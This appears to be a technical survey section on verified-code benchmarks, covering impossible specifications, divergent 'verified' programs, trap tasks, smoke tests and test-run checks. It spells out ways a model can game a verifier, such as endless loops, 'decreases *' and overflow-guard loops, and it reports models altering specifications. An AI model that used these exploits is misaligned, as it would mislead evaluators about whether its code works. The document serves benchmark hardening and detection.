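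### Postconditions that no output meets

The contract below asks for the position of x in a list, but its author forgot to require that x is in the list. The rest is a solution that a model could submit if the harness allows `decreases *`:

```
method Find(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < |s| && s[i] == x
  decreases *
{
  i := 0;
  while s[i] != x
    invariant 0 <= i < |s|
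    decreases *
  {
    i := if i + 1 < |s| then i + 1 else 0;
  }
}
```

The loop exits only when `s[i]` equals x, so the postcondition holds on exit. The method returns the first position of x if x is in the list, and otherwise cycles through the list forever.

No terminating method can meet this contract. The precondition allows the list [1] with x = 2, but the only valid index is 0, where the list holds 1. Any return value would therefore violate the postcondition.

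In general, let P(x) be the precondition and Q(x, y) the postcondition for input x and output y. A specification is impossible if:

∃x. P(x) ∧ ∀y. ¬Q(x, y)

Suppose a sound verifier accepts a program for such a specification under partial correctness, with no escape hatch involved. Run the program on the input x from the formula:

1. If the program returned an output y, then Q(x, y) would hold, because the verifier proved it.
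2. No y satisfies Q(x, y), so the program never returns on x.

Under partial correctness, every program that verifies must therefore diverge on that input. Total correctness also requires the program to return, so no program can verify. No model can earn the point for an impossible task under total correctness, but under partial correctness a model can earn it only by submitting divergent code.

The non-termination can be hard to notice because `Find` contains no `while true` and gives the right answer on every test in which x is present.

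To clear a specification, a reviewer can prove the opposite statement:

∀x. P(x) → ∃y. Q(x, y)

A reference solution that verifies under total correctness also proves that the required y exists, since its output is that y. Neither proof rules out a precondition that no input satisfies, so the stored input is still necessary.

### Impossible specifications in VERINA and CLEVER

Gloeckle and colleagues used models to look for impossible specifications in VERINA. For each task, they generated the first formula above as a theorem. The model could either prove this theorem or write a verified program, and was not told which was possible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proved 11 of the 189 specifications impossible, and the other models proved 12. GPT-5 succeeded in 347 of 384 attempts, presumably 32 at each of the 12.

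WybeCoder's best VERINA score, 74.1% (140 tasks), counts these disproofs as solved tasks. The system wrote verified programs for about 128 of the 140, which is 72% of the 177 tasks that nobody had shown to be impossible.

The disproofs also limit what anyone can score on the original tasks. A system that gets credit only for verified programs can solve at most 177 of 189, or 93.7%. At least two published scores are higher:

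- Harmonic, a company that builds the prover Aristotle, reported 96.8%, according to Gloeckle and colleagues. It also proved 23 of the benchmark's reference implementations incorrect, so its score probably counts disproofs.
- Maestro, the multi-agent system from the previous section, solved all 189 tasks. It may have used a corrected version of VERINA.

Before relying on a score above the limit, a reader should find out which explanation applies, because a loophole would also produce one.

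For CLEVER, Gloeckle and colleagues fixed the impossible specifications they found while translating the benchmark, so they didn't need disproofs. They mention "several" corrected errors but don't say how many of these made a specification impossible.

Two other projects found errors in the same benchmarks. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found errors by running the reference specifications on the benchmarks' test cases, and found a few more in VERINA using the prover Aristotle. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), provers came across errors while attempting the tasks. Aristotle found them by trying to prove the negation of its goal, and Claude Code, a coding agent, described them in its replies.

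| Source | VERINA | CLEVER | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | 12 | no count | specifications proved impossible |
| *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* | 16 of 189 | 18 of 161 | specifications with any defect |
| *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* | 6 | 17 | faulty entries, including wrong implementations |

Only the first row counts impossible specifications. The others include specifications that are too weak or wrong. Of the 23 fixes in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, nine corrected the logic of a specification, six an implementation and three a boundary error. The remaining five added a precondition that had been left out, which is also the mistake in `Find`.

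VERINA has addressed 15 of the 16 defects reported in it. CLEVER acknowledged all 18 defects reported in it but had not released fixes when the paper appeared. Scores on either benchmark therefore need a version number.

### Impossible tasks as traps

A benchmark builder can also deliberately include impossible tasks. These tasks have no honest solution, so if the harness marks one as solved, the harness has a loophole. This proposal is an inference from the argument above, not a description of an existing benchmark.

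An `assume`, a weakened contract or a bug in the verifier would have the same effect as an endless loop, so someone has to read the accepted solution to find the cause.

A good trap looks like an ordinary task. A postcondition of `false` would work, but a model might recognise it as a test. `Find` is more natural, and it has a solvable version that adds `requires x in s`. A sound harness should accept solutions only to the solvable version. `Find` also catches accidental divergence, because a model could write the circular search without intending to cheat. The 12 disproved VERINA specifications would also make good traps in their uncorrected form.

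The builder should prove that a trap task is impossible before including it, and should not count it towards the score. Letting the model submit a disproof, as WybeCoder does, also gives it an honest way to finish the task.

An unsolved trap is weak evidence that the harness is sound, because the model may never have tried the exploit. Suppose a model adds an endless loop in 0.1% of its attempts, independently each time, and the harness accepts it:

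| Traps | Attempts per trap | Chance that at least one trap is solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 256 | 92% |

The real rate on traps could be higher than on ordinary tasks, because every honest attempt at a trap fails. Even so, traps don't replace a negative control. Their advantage is that they can reveal exploits the builder didn't think of.

A trap with an impossible specification doesn't catch the Lean `search` exploit from the previous section, because `search` needs a proof that a correct answer exists. A Lean benchmark could instead ask for a function that exists but that no program can compute, such as one that decides whether any given program halts. For each program, either `true` or `false` is the correct answer, so the existence proof is easy and a version of `search` should verify. If the harness accepts that solution, it doesn't ensure that the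 running program computes what the proof describes.

### What each review method catches

| Method | Task file permits divergence | Empty precondition | Impossible postcondition | Postcondition too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted version | only if it covers termination | yes | yes | yes |
| Trying trivial solutions, with termination required | no | yes | **no** | often |
| Known input-output pairs | no | yes | on tested inputs | on tested pairs |
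| Terminating reference solution | no | no | yes | no |

The first row assumes that the trusted version doesn't have the same fault and that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

In the critique stage of AlphaVerus (Aggarwal et al.), a language model judges whether a Dafny program and its Verus translation have the same preconditions and postconditions. The model gives 32 answers per translation, and the system discards the translation if enough of them are negative. The prompt allows the translation to add limits on input size that prevent overflow. For a Fibonacci function, for example, n ≤ 47 is acceptable but n ≤ 5 is not.

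One of the paper's example translations contains an error that this check should have caught. The Dafny source defines R(0) = 0. For larger n, it subtracts n from R(n − 1) if R(n − 1) is greater than n, and adds n otherwise. The Verus postcondition instead requires the result to be n(n + 1)/2. The two agree for n from 0 to 3, but for n = 4 the source gives 2 and the translation gives 10. The paper presents its translations as having passed the critique stage, so the comparison model presumably accepted this one.

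The prompt also tells the model to focus on the `requires` and `ensures` clauses. A translation can therefore count as equivalent even if the Dafny version has to terminate and the Verus version doesn't have to.

**Trivial solutions.** AlphaVerus's second reviewer, the exploit model, checks for specifications that are too weak. It tries to satisfy each specification with one to five lines of code, usually by returning a constant. In the prompt's example, a function that should compute a power of two has the postcondition `result == result`, which any number satisfies. The model makes 32 attempts per specification. If Verus accepts one of them, the system discards the translation and keeps the exploit as an example for later rounds. The final collection contained 247 accepted translations and 579 specification-exploit pairs.

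This method can flag sound specifications as weak if the verifier permits divergence. It treats a trivial solution that verifies as evidence of a weak specification, but `loop {}` verifies against every specification. If 1% of the exploit model's attempts contained such a loop, the method would wrongly flag a sound specification 28% of the time after 32 independent attempts, and 81% of the time if 5% did. Such loops would probably become more common over time, because each successful one would become an example for the exploit model.

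AlphaVerus used a Verus release that accepted endless loops, so this may have happened in some cases. It can't have happened in every case, since about 45% of the source programs still got an accepted translation. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many of the 579 exploits contained an endless loop.

Requiring termination rules out non-terminating solutions, but testing with an exploit model still won't detect impossible specifications. No terminating program satisfies an impossible specification, so the model always fails on it, just as it would on a perfect one. A benchmark that removes only the specifications the model exploits will therefore keep all its impossible ones.

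Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, uses stricter criteria for a related search. The study removed or weakened one postcondition in each of 12 Verus tasks and asked four models for a wrong program that the weaker contract accepts. A program counted only if it met four conditions:

1. It verifies against the weakened contract.
2. It fails verification once the original postcondition is back.
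3. It compiles and runs.
4. Its output differs from the expected output in at least one official test.

The prompt also forbids loops, but the second condition would exclude an endless loop anyway, because under partial correctness such a loop verifies against both contracts. In an ordinary review, nobody knows which postcondition is missing, so the reviewer has to rely on the other conditions. The fourth condition is the most useful of these because a program that never returns has no output to compare.

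The models found such programs in 85 of 144 cases when they made three independent attempts, but in only 39 when they received compiler, verifier and test feedback between attempts. The feedback apparently led them towards correct programs. The effect comes from a small set of tasks and did not appear in Dafny or Lean, but independent attempts are a reasonable default for an exploit model in Verus.

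A reviewer can also check a specification against inputs whose correct outputs are known. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an environment in which models write Verus specifications, has separate tests for preconditions and postconditions. The postcondition tests include correct outputs, which the specification should accept, and incorrect ones, which it should reject. Some tests are hidden from the model.

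The correct outputs matter most for finding impossible specifications. If a specification accepts an output for some input, it can be satisfied on that input. Incorrect outputs alone would be misleading, because an impossible postcondition rejects all of them and so appears correct. A specification that rejects a correct output is wrong, but it may not be impossible, since it could accept some other output.

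In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, this method found 13 of VERINA's 16 defects in nine minutes, while a check based on Aristotle took about eight hours. However, the method covers only the tested inputs. For `Find`, it would reveal the fault only if a test searched for a missing element. It also can't show whether the task permits divergence, because every example describes a run that finished.

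Human reviewers also miss gaps in specifications. For WybeCoder's Heapsort, Gloeckle and colleagues wrote the specifications of three subroutines by hand, with help from a language model. The specification of `heapify` didn't require elements outside the heap to stay unchanged, and neither the researchers nor the model caught the omission. The system still produced a verified sort, because it added a selection sort to the main routine. The researchers found the gap when they read the model's comment in the solution explaining the extra sort.

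Reading a few trial solutions before release is therefore worthwhile, especially those that do more work than the task should need. If the verifier had permitted divergence, an endless loop would have been an easier way to exploit the same gap. A person also has to decide whether a task's program is supposed to stop at all.

### Tasks that should run forever

For a server or an event loop, a postcondition on the whole program is useless, because a loop that ignores every request would satisfy it too. The benchmark should instead specify what happens in each iteration, as in this Dafny sketch:

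```
method Step(s: State, r: Request) returns (s': State, a: Answer)
  requires Valid(s)
  ensures Valid(s') && Correct(s, r, s', a)

method Serve(start: State)
  requires Valid(start)
  decreases *
{
  var s := start;
  while true
    invariant Valid(s)
    decreases *
  {
    var r := Receive();
    var next, answer := Step(s, r);
    Send(answer);
    s := next;
  }
}
```

The benchmark supplies `Serve`, and the model writes only the body of `Step`. Because `Step` has no `decreases *`, Dafny requires it to terminate. The first state is valid, and if the state is valid when a request arrives, `Step` returns a correct answer and another valid state. By induction, every request that arrives gets a correct answer, as long as `Receive` and `Send` return.

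The builder should list `Serve` as an exception, recording the task, the function and the reason, and the harness should allow the annotation only on that function. In Verus, `Serve` would need `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` and should have no postcondition so that a model can't use it like the non-terminating helper in the Verus section.

For programs that might not stop, such as the Collatz loop, the task can set a step limit, like the fuel in the Lean examples. It can then ask for the number of steps needed to reach 1 if the loop gets there within the limit, and for `None` otherwise.

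## Checking accepted solutions for divergence

A ban can miss an unusual spelling of a forbidden construct, and a benchmark can use a verifier release that accepts endless loops. Solutions that have already passed should therefore go through two more checks. The first is a smoke test, which runs the verifier again to look for unreachable code. It comes first because it takes little compute and needs no test inputs. The second check compiles the solution and runs it.

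### Asking the verifier to prove false

A smoke test inserts `assert false` into the program. If the verifier accepts the assertion, it believes that no run reaches that point. This is `forty_two` from the Verus section with the extra line just before the return value:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn forty_two() -> (r: u64)
    ensures r == 42,
{
    loop { assert(true); }
    assert(false);   // inserted by the harness
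    1
}
```

Verus should accept the new line because it assumes `false` after the loop. In a terminating version that just returns 42, Verus has no contradiction from which to prove the assertion, so the assertion fails. The harness therefore raises an alarm when verification succeeds, the reverse of the usual rule.

If a function ends with a call such as `helper()`, and the endless loop is inside the helper, an `assert false` placed before the call fails just as it would in code that terminates. The harness therefore has to store the call's result, assert `false`, and then return the result. It should also test one return at a time. A verifier assumes each assertion after checking it, so a failed `assert false` makes any later one on the same path succeed.

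Adding `ensures false` to the function's contract avoids both problems, because the verifier then has to prove `false` at every return. In Dijkstra's terms, the harness checks whether the precondition implies wlp(C, false), which describes the states from which C diverges. This also works for recursive functions, even though the verifier assumes `false` after each recursive call. A function that ever returns must have a path that returns without a recursive call, and the proof fails on that path.

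`ensures false` verifies only if no return can be reached. An assertion at a single return can also catch a function that handles the empty list correctly but loops forever on every other input. However, legitimate code sometimes contains an unreachable return, for example in a branch that the precondition rules out. A benchmark builder could therefore automatically reject solutions that verify with `ensures false` and have a person review those flagged only by the assertion.

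### Smoke tests built into verifiers

Some tools can run a similar check themselves, including Boogie, the intermediate verifier that Dafny translates programs into, and Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C.

| Tool | Option | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Boogie | `/smoke` | places in the program where `false` is provable |
| Dafny | `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` | claims proved from contradictory assumptions |
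| Frama-C, WP plugin | `-wp-smoke-tests` | contradictory preconditions, unreachable code, calls that never return |

Options like these change between releases, so benchmark builders should look them up in the installed version's help text and test them on a known case, such as the Dafny method `Impossible`.

Dafny's warning can also appear on valid proofs by contradiction. A harness should therefore act on warnings about the task's postcondition and ignore those about assertions inside a proof.

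### What a smoke test can't settle

An alarm has more than one possible cause. A precondition that no input meets also sets it off, even for a perfectly good program. The test for such preconditions from the previous section, `assert false` at the start of the function, separates the cases:

| `assert false` at the start | `ensures false` | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | no input meets the precondition |
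| rejected | accepted | the function never returns, or its proof uses a false assumption |
| rejected | rejected | no alarm, though some inputs may still diverge |

The second row includes solutions with a hidden `assume(false)` and programs like the Dafny class `Omega`, whose compiled code may return. The harness should reject all of these, so it doesn't need to distinguish them.

If the verifier times out, the test is inconclusive. Timeouts are expected on solutions that terminate, because the solver is looking for a contradiction that doesn't exist and may search until it reaches the time limit. A short limit is usually enough, because the solver needs very little work to find the contradiction after `while true`.

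The more serious gap is that `ensures false` verifies only if the function diverges on every permitted input. This function is supposed to add up the numbers from 0 to n:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn triangle(n: u64) -> (s: u64)
    requires n <= 1000,
    ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2,
{
    while n != 0 { }
    0
}
```

The loop exits only if n is 0, and 0 is the correct answer for that input. Verus should therefore accept the function, even though the function hangs on 1,000 of its 1,001 permitted inputs. The function also passes both versions of the smoke test, because the run with n = 0 reaches the return. `Find`, the circular search from the previous section, passes for the same reason.

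Smoke tests are also of little use in Lean, where a `partial def` that never returns doesn't make `False` provable. Running the program is a more useful check.

### Choosing inputs for a test run

Running `triangle` once with n = 5 exposes the divergence. A test for divergence needs only an input that meets the precondition and a time limit, not the expected output.

The input has to meet the precondition because a correct solution may hang on one that doesn't, as division by repeated subtraction does when the divisor is 0. The simplest approach is to generate random inputs and discard the invalid ones, but this rarely produces a valid input when the precondition is demanding. For example, if the precondition requires a sorted list, a random list of ten different numbers meets it about once in 3.6 million tries.

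*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by verifying the input generator as well. The benchmark has 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with Verus specifications. For each one, a language model writes a generator whose postcondition implies the problem's precondition, together with a proof, and Verus checks it. Every input the generator returns is therefore valid. A generator that never returns could also pass verification, but it would produce no inputs, which is easy to notice. Some generators sample at random, while others target likely mistakes by using the smallest and largest permitted sizes, many duplicates, or values close to overflow.

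*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) mentions 61 further problems in the VeriContest repository that have no test suites, because each problem needs its own program to judge outputs. Given valid inputs, a harness could still check whether solutions to these problems hang.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a solution diverges on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces. If the tests are independent, all k of them miss the problem with probability (1 − p)^k:

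| Tests | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 268 | almost 0 | 6.8% | 76% |
| 299 | almost 0 | 5.0% | 74% |

At p = 1%, a 95% chance of detection requires at least 299 tests. The rows for 5 and 268 tests are based on the median number of tests per problem in two benchmarks, 5 in VERINA and 268.5 in VeriContest.

A deliberate exploit probably has a large p, because under partial correctness an endless loop removes the need for a proof only on the inputs that reach it. A model whose program diverges on 1% of inputs still has to prove it correct on the other 99%. Related evidence comes from programs with wrong outputs. Agrawal had models write deliberately wrong programs for weakened contracts and held out two test cases per task. Of 85 programs that failed an official test, 79 also failed at least one of the held-out tests. Programs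 built to exploit a gap therefore seem to go wrong on many inputs, though these were short expressions without loops.

Small values of p are more likely when the model has trouble with one part of the proof. Verus requires a proof that additions don't overflow. A model that can't find one could write this inside its loop:

```
if total > u64::MAX - x { loop { } }
total = total + x;
```

The first line loops forever if the total would overflow, so any run that gets past it is safe from overflow and the proof succeeds. If the precondition guarantees that the total fits, no input triggers the loop, and the program is correct even though nobody has proved that it terminates. Otherwise, finding the problem takes a test with very large values, because small random numbers never trigger the loop. This is a good reason to include boundary cases.

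In the extreme case, a program might diverge on just one 32-bit input. Finding that input with 95% probability would take about 13 billion random tests.

Line coverage helps only if the harness measures it on the model's submission. VeriContest's tests cover 99.6% of the lines in its verified reference code, and VERINA's cover 100%, but neither figure includes branches that exist only in a model's solution. That measurement would show which of the submission's branches no test entered, and a reviewer could check whether those branches contain loops.

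### Why a termination proof doesn't replace the test

A verifier that requires a termination measure still accepts this function:

```
fn slow_forty_two() -> (r: u64)
    ensures r == 42,
{
    let mut i: u64 = 0;
    while i < u64::MAX
        decreases u64::MAX - i,
    {
        i = i + 1;
    }
    42
}
```

The loop takes almost 2^64 steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about 585 years.

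The program is useless, but its proof isn't vacuous, because the end of the loop is reachable and the verifier has to prove the postcondition for the value the function returns. With 1 in place of 42, verification would fail. Adding such a loop therefore doesn't help a model pass verification with a solution it can't prove, and smoke tests correctly don't flag the loop.

Slow solutions are more likely to come from honest attempts that use brute force. Trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the next square exceeds x is an easy way to compute an integer square root, and easy to verify. For the largest 64-bit x it takes about 4.3 billion steps, or a little over four seconds at a billion steps a second. Sorting by trying every order of the elements is much slower. 20 elements have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which would take 77 years to try at a billion orders a second. Both programs meet their specifications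 because an ordinary postcondition doesn't limit running time.

The specification may encourage this. Xie and colleagues found almost no timeouts when models wrote code from a description alone. When the prompt also contained the formal specification, 42 of Claude Opus 4.7's 1,006 programs timed out, as did 24 of GPT-5.5's. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models turned "for all" and "there exists" directly into loops over every candidate. The figures help show how models come to write slow code, but they don't measure how often verified code hangs, because these programs had not been through the verifier.

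Compiler optimisation can make these runs misleading by deleting loops. A compiler may delete the loop in `slow_forty_two` because nothing uses its result, after which the program returns at once. That is harmless, since the compiled program then works. Deleting an endless loop, however, can hide the divergence the check is meant to detect. The C and C++ standards allow compilers to assume that certain loops finish, and older releases of the Rust compiler had a bug that sometimes removed endless ones. If a compiler removed the loop from `forty_two`, the function would return 1 and fail a test of its output. If it removed the loop from `rolling_max`, the function would return the right maxima and pass every test, although its proof depends on the loop. The safest course is to switch optimisation off for these runs and time the reference solution with the same settings.

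### Setting the time limit

VeriContest allows one second per test. For its smaller edition, VeriContest Lite, Xie and colleagues excluded problems whose reference solution takes more than half a second on any test, to reduce the effect of differences in hardware and system load.

If the only aim is to catch divergence, the limit can be much longer, say the larger of one second and ten times the reference solution's slowest run. An endless loop will exceed any limit, and a long limit adds machine time only for solutions that hang or run very slowly. The harness can stop at the first timeout.

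The reference solution has to be compiled and run the same way as the submission, because a time limit chosen for hand-written C++ is a poor guide to how long Dafny code compiled to Python should take.

The harness also needs a memory limit, because divergent programs don't always run until the time limit. Endless recursion often overflows the stack, and an endless loop that keeps extending a list runs out of memory. Programs that would terminate can also fail in either way, so the harness should record which limit the program hit.

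### Telling a slow program from a divergent one

A timeout shows only that the program didn't return in time. In many cases the harness can find out more:

1. **Search for code without a termination proof.** In Dafny, a solution with no `decreases *` and no other escape hatch has a termination proof, so a timeout almost certainly means that it is slow. The same goes for a recent Verus release and its termination attributes.
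2. **Run the smallest permitted inputs.** Brute-force sorting finishes at once on three elements. A program that hangs on a list of length one probably never returns.
3. **Ask the verifier to prove that the program never returns on the input that timed out.** This takes another smoke test, with a narrower precondition.

For `Find`, suppose that the run with the list [1] and x = 2 timed out. The harness keeps the method's body and changes its contract:

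```
method FindOnThisInput(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires s == [1] && x == 2
  ensures false
  decreases *
```

The loop's invariant requires i to be a valid index, so i must be 0. The loop exits only if `s[i]` equals x, which here would mean 1 = 2. Dafny should therefore accept `ensures false`, which would prove that the method never returns on this input. A slow program can't pass this test if the verifier is sound and the code contains no escape hatch. A rejection is inconclusive, because the model's invariants may be too weak for the new proof.

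How to score a timeout depends on what the benchmark is for. If it measures whether models can write usable verified programs, slow solutions should fail along with divergent ones. If it measures skill at proofs, only divergent solutions should fail. Readers can apply either standard if the benchmark publishes how many solutions verified, how many of those also passed every test and how many timed out.

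### Which benchmarks run verified solutions

At least three benchmarks for verified code also run the programs:

| | VERINA | VeriContest | LCB-Pro-Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Lean | Rust with Verus | Dafny, compiled to Python |
| Tests per problem | median 5, at most 13 | median 268.5, at most 395 | original contest tests |
| Time limit | none stated | one second per test | original contest limits |
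| Must a solution pass the tests to count? | yes, for end-to-end credit | yes, for end-to-end credit | no, reported separately |

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tests generated code with Lean's `#guard` command, which evaluates an expression and reports an error unless the result is true. A call to a function like `spin` would run until something external stopped it, so anyone reusing the harness should check that it has a time limit. The published results for generated code distinguish programs that don't compile, fail a test or pass, with no separate category for timeouts.

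Other groups that evaluate systems on VERINA's tasks may not run these tests. A VERINA score is therefore evidence of termination only if the evaluation ran them.

VeriContest gives end-to-end credit only if the model's specification passes its own checks, Verus accepts the proof, and the code passes every test within the time limit. Xie and colleagues run Verus with `--no-cheating`, which they say disallows `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `assume_specification`. They don't list the termination attribute. If the flag allows that attribute, the tests would still catch any solution that hangs on even a modest share of inputs.

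When the task is only to add a proof to existing code, VeriContest instead compares the output with the original and rejects it if the specification or the code has changed. Such changes account for 36% of GPT-5.5's failures on this task. Xie and colleagues don't say what the changes were, and most may be innocent.

VeriContest's error analysis attributes timeouts to slow programs and does not consider divergence as a possible cause. It also does not report how many programs verified and then timed out.

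The clearest figures on verified programs that don't finish come from Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*. AxDafny is an agent that writes Dafny code and repairs it using the verifier's error messages. Its authors tested it on LCB-Pro-Dafny, their translation of 250 contest problems into Dafny, then compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran them on the original tests:

| | Easy | Medium | Both |
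|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Verified | 75 | 52 | 127 |
| Verified and passed all tests | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Exceeded the time limit | 39 | 44 | 83 |
| Exceeded the memory limit | 4 | 2 | 6 |

About two thirds of the verified solutions timed out, and none failed because of a wrong answer. Endless loops would produce this pattern, but so would correct code that is too slow.

Breen and colleagues blame slowness, because their specifications don't limit running time and Dafny's sets and maps are slow once compiled to Python, a problem they could only partly fix. They are probably right about most of the 83 solutions, since an agent that often used endless loops would have verified more than 56% of the 250 problems.

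The published checks don't rule out divergence, however. The text filter rejects `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `assume` and `{:extern}`, but the paper doesn't list `decreases *`. Another check confirms that the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still present, which wouldn't stop a model from adding `decreases *` to the signature. A language model then looks for other kinds of cheating and may or may not flag it. Searching the 83 solutions for `decreases *` would take minutes and settle most of the question, because any solution without it is almost certainly just slow.

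The benchmark's own tasks are an unlikely source of vacuous proofs. Any placeholder implementation would verify against a specification with a contradictory precondition, but when Breen and colleagues tried placeholders against the benchmark's specifications, none verified.

### Proving non-termination statically

Static analysers can prove that a program diverges without running it. Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024), in *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, present one called Pulse∞, built on Meta's analyser Pulse. It rests on a rule for loops that looks much like Hoare's:

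```
   [p and B]  C  [p and B]
------------------------------
[p and B]  while B do C  [∞]
```

The premise is that from every state where p and the loop condition B hold, some run of the body C finishes in a state where both hold again. The conclusion is that from every such state the loop has a run that never ends, because it can always run C again.

In `triangle`, B is n ≠ 0 and p can be `true`. The empty body changes nothing, so the loop diverges for every n except 0. In `Find`, p is the condition that x isn't in the list and i is a valid index. The body moves i to another valid index and doesn't change the list, so `s[i]` still differs from x and the loop never exits.

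The direction of the premise matters. Suppose it instead required every state satisfying p and B to be reachable by running the body from another such state. The loop `while x > 0 do x := x - 1` would meet this requirement, since any positive x can be reached from x + 1, and the rule would wrongly prove that the loop runs forever. The actual premise fails at x = 1, because the body sets x to 0 and the loop stops.

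A harness can apply a simpler form of the same idea during a test run by checking whether the program returns to an earlier state at the same point in the code. A deterministic program without outside input that does this will repeat itself forever. `Find` returns to an earlier state after one trip round the list. This check misses non-terminating programs whose state never repeats, such as a loop that keeps increasing an unbounded integer. The rule handles those too, because p describes a set of states rather than a single state.

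Proving divergence suits a benchmark because a correct proof never flags a program that is merely slow. Pulse∞ produced no false positives on a standard set of test programs, though it missed some divergence bugs that other tools found. It analysed OpenSSL's 804,000 lines in under two minutes and found four previously unknown divergence bugs.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied such a prover to verified code written by language models. Raad and colleagues ran Pulse∞ on C and C++ libraries, so solutions in Dafny, Verus or Lean would need to be translated or checked with a similar tool for those languages. When a solution has timed out on a known input, the narrowed smoke test is easier to try because the benchmark already has the verifier and the model has written the invariants.
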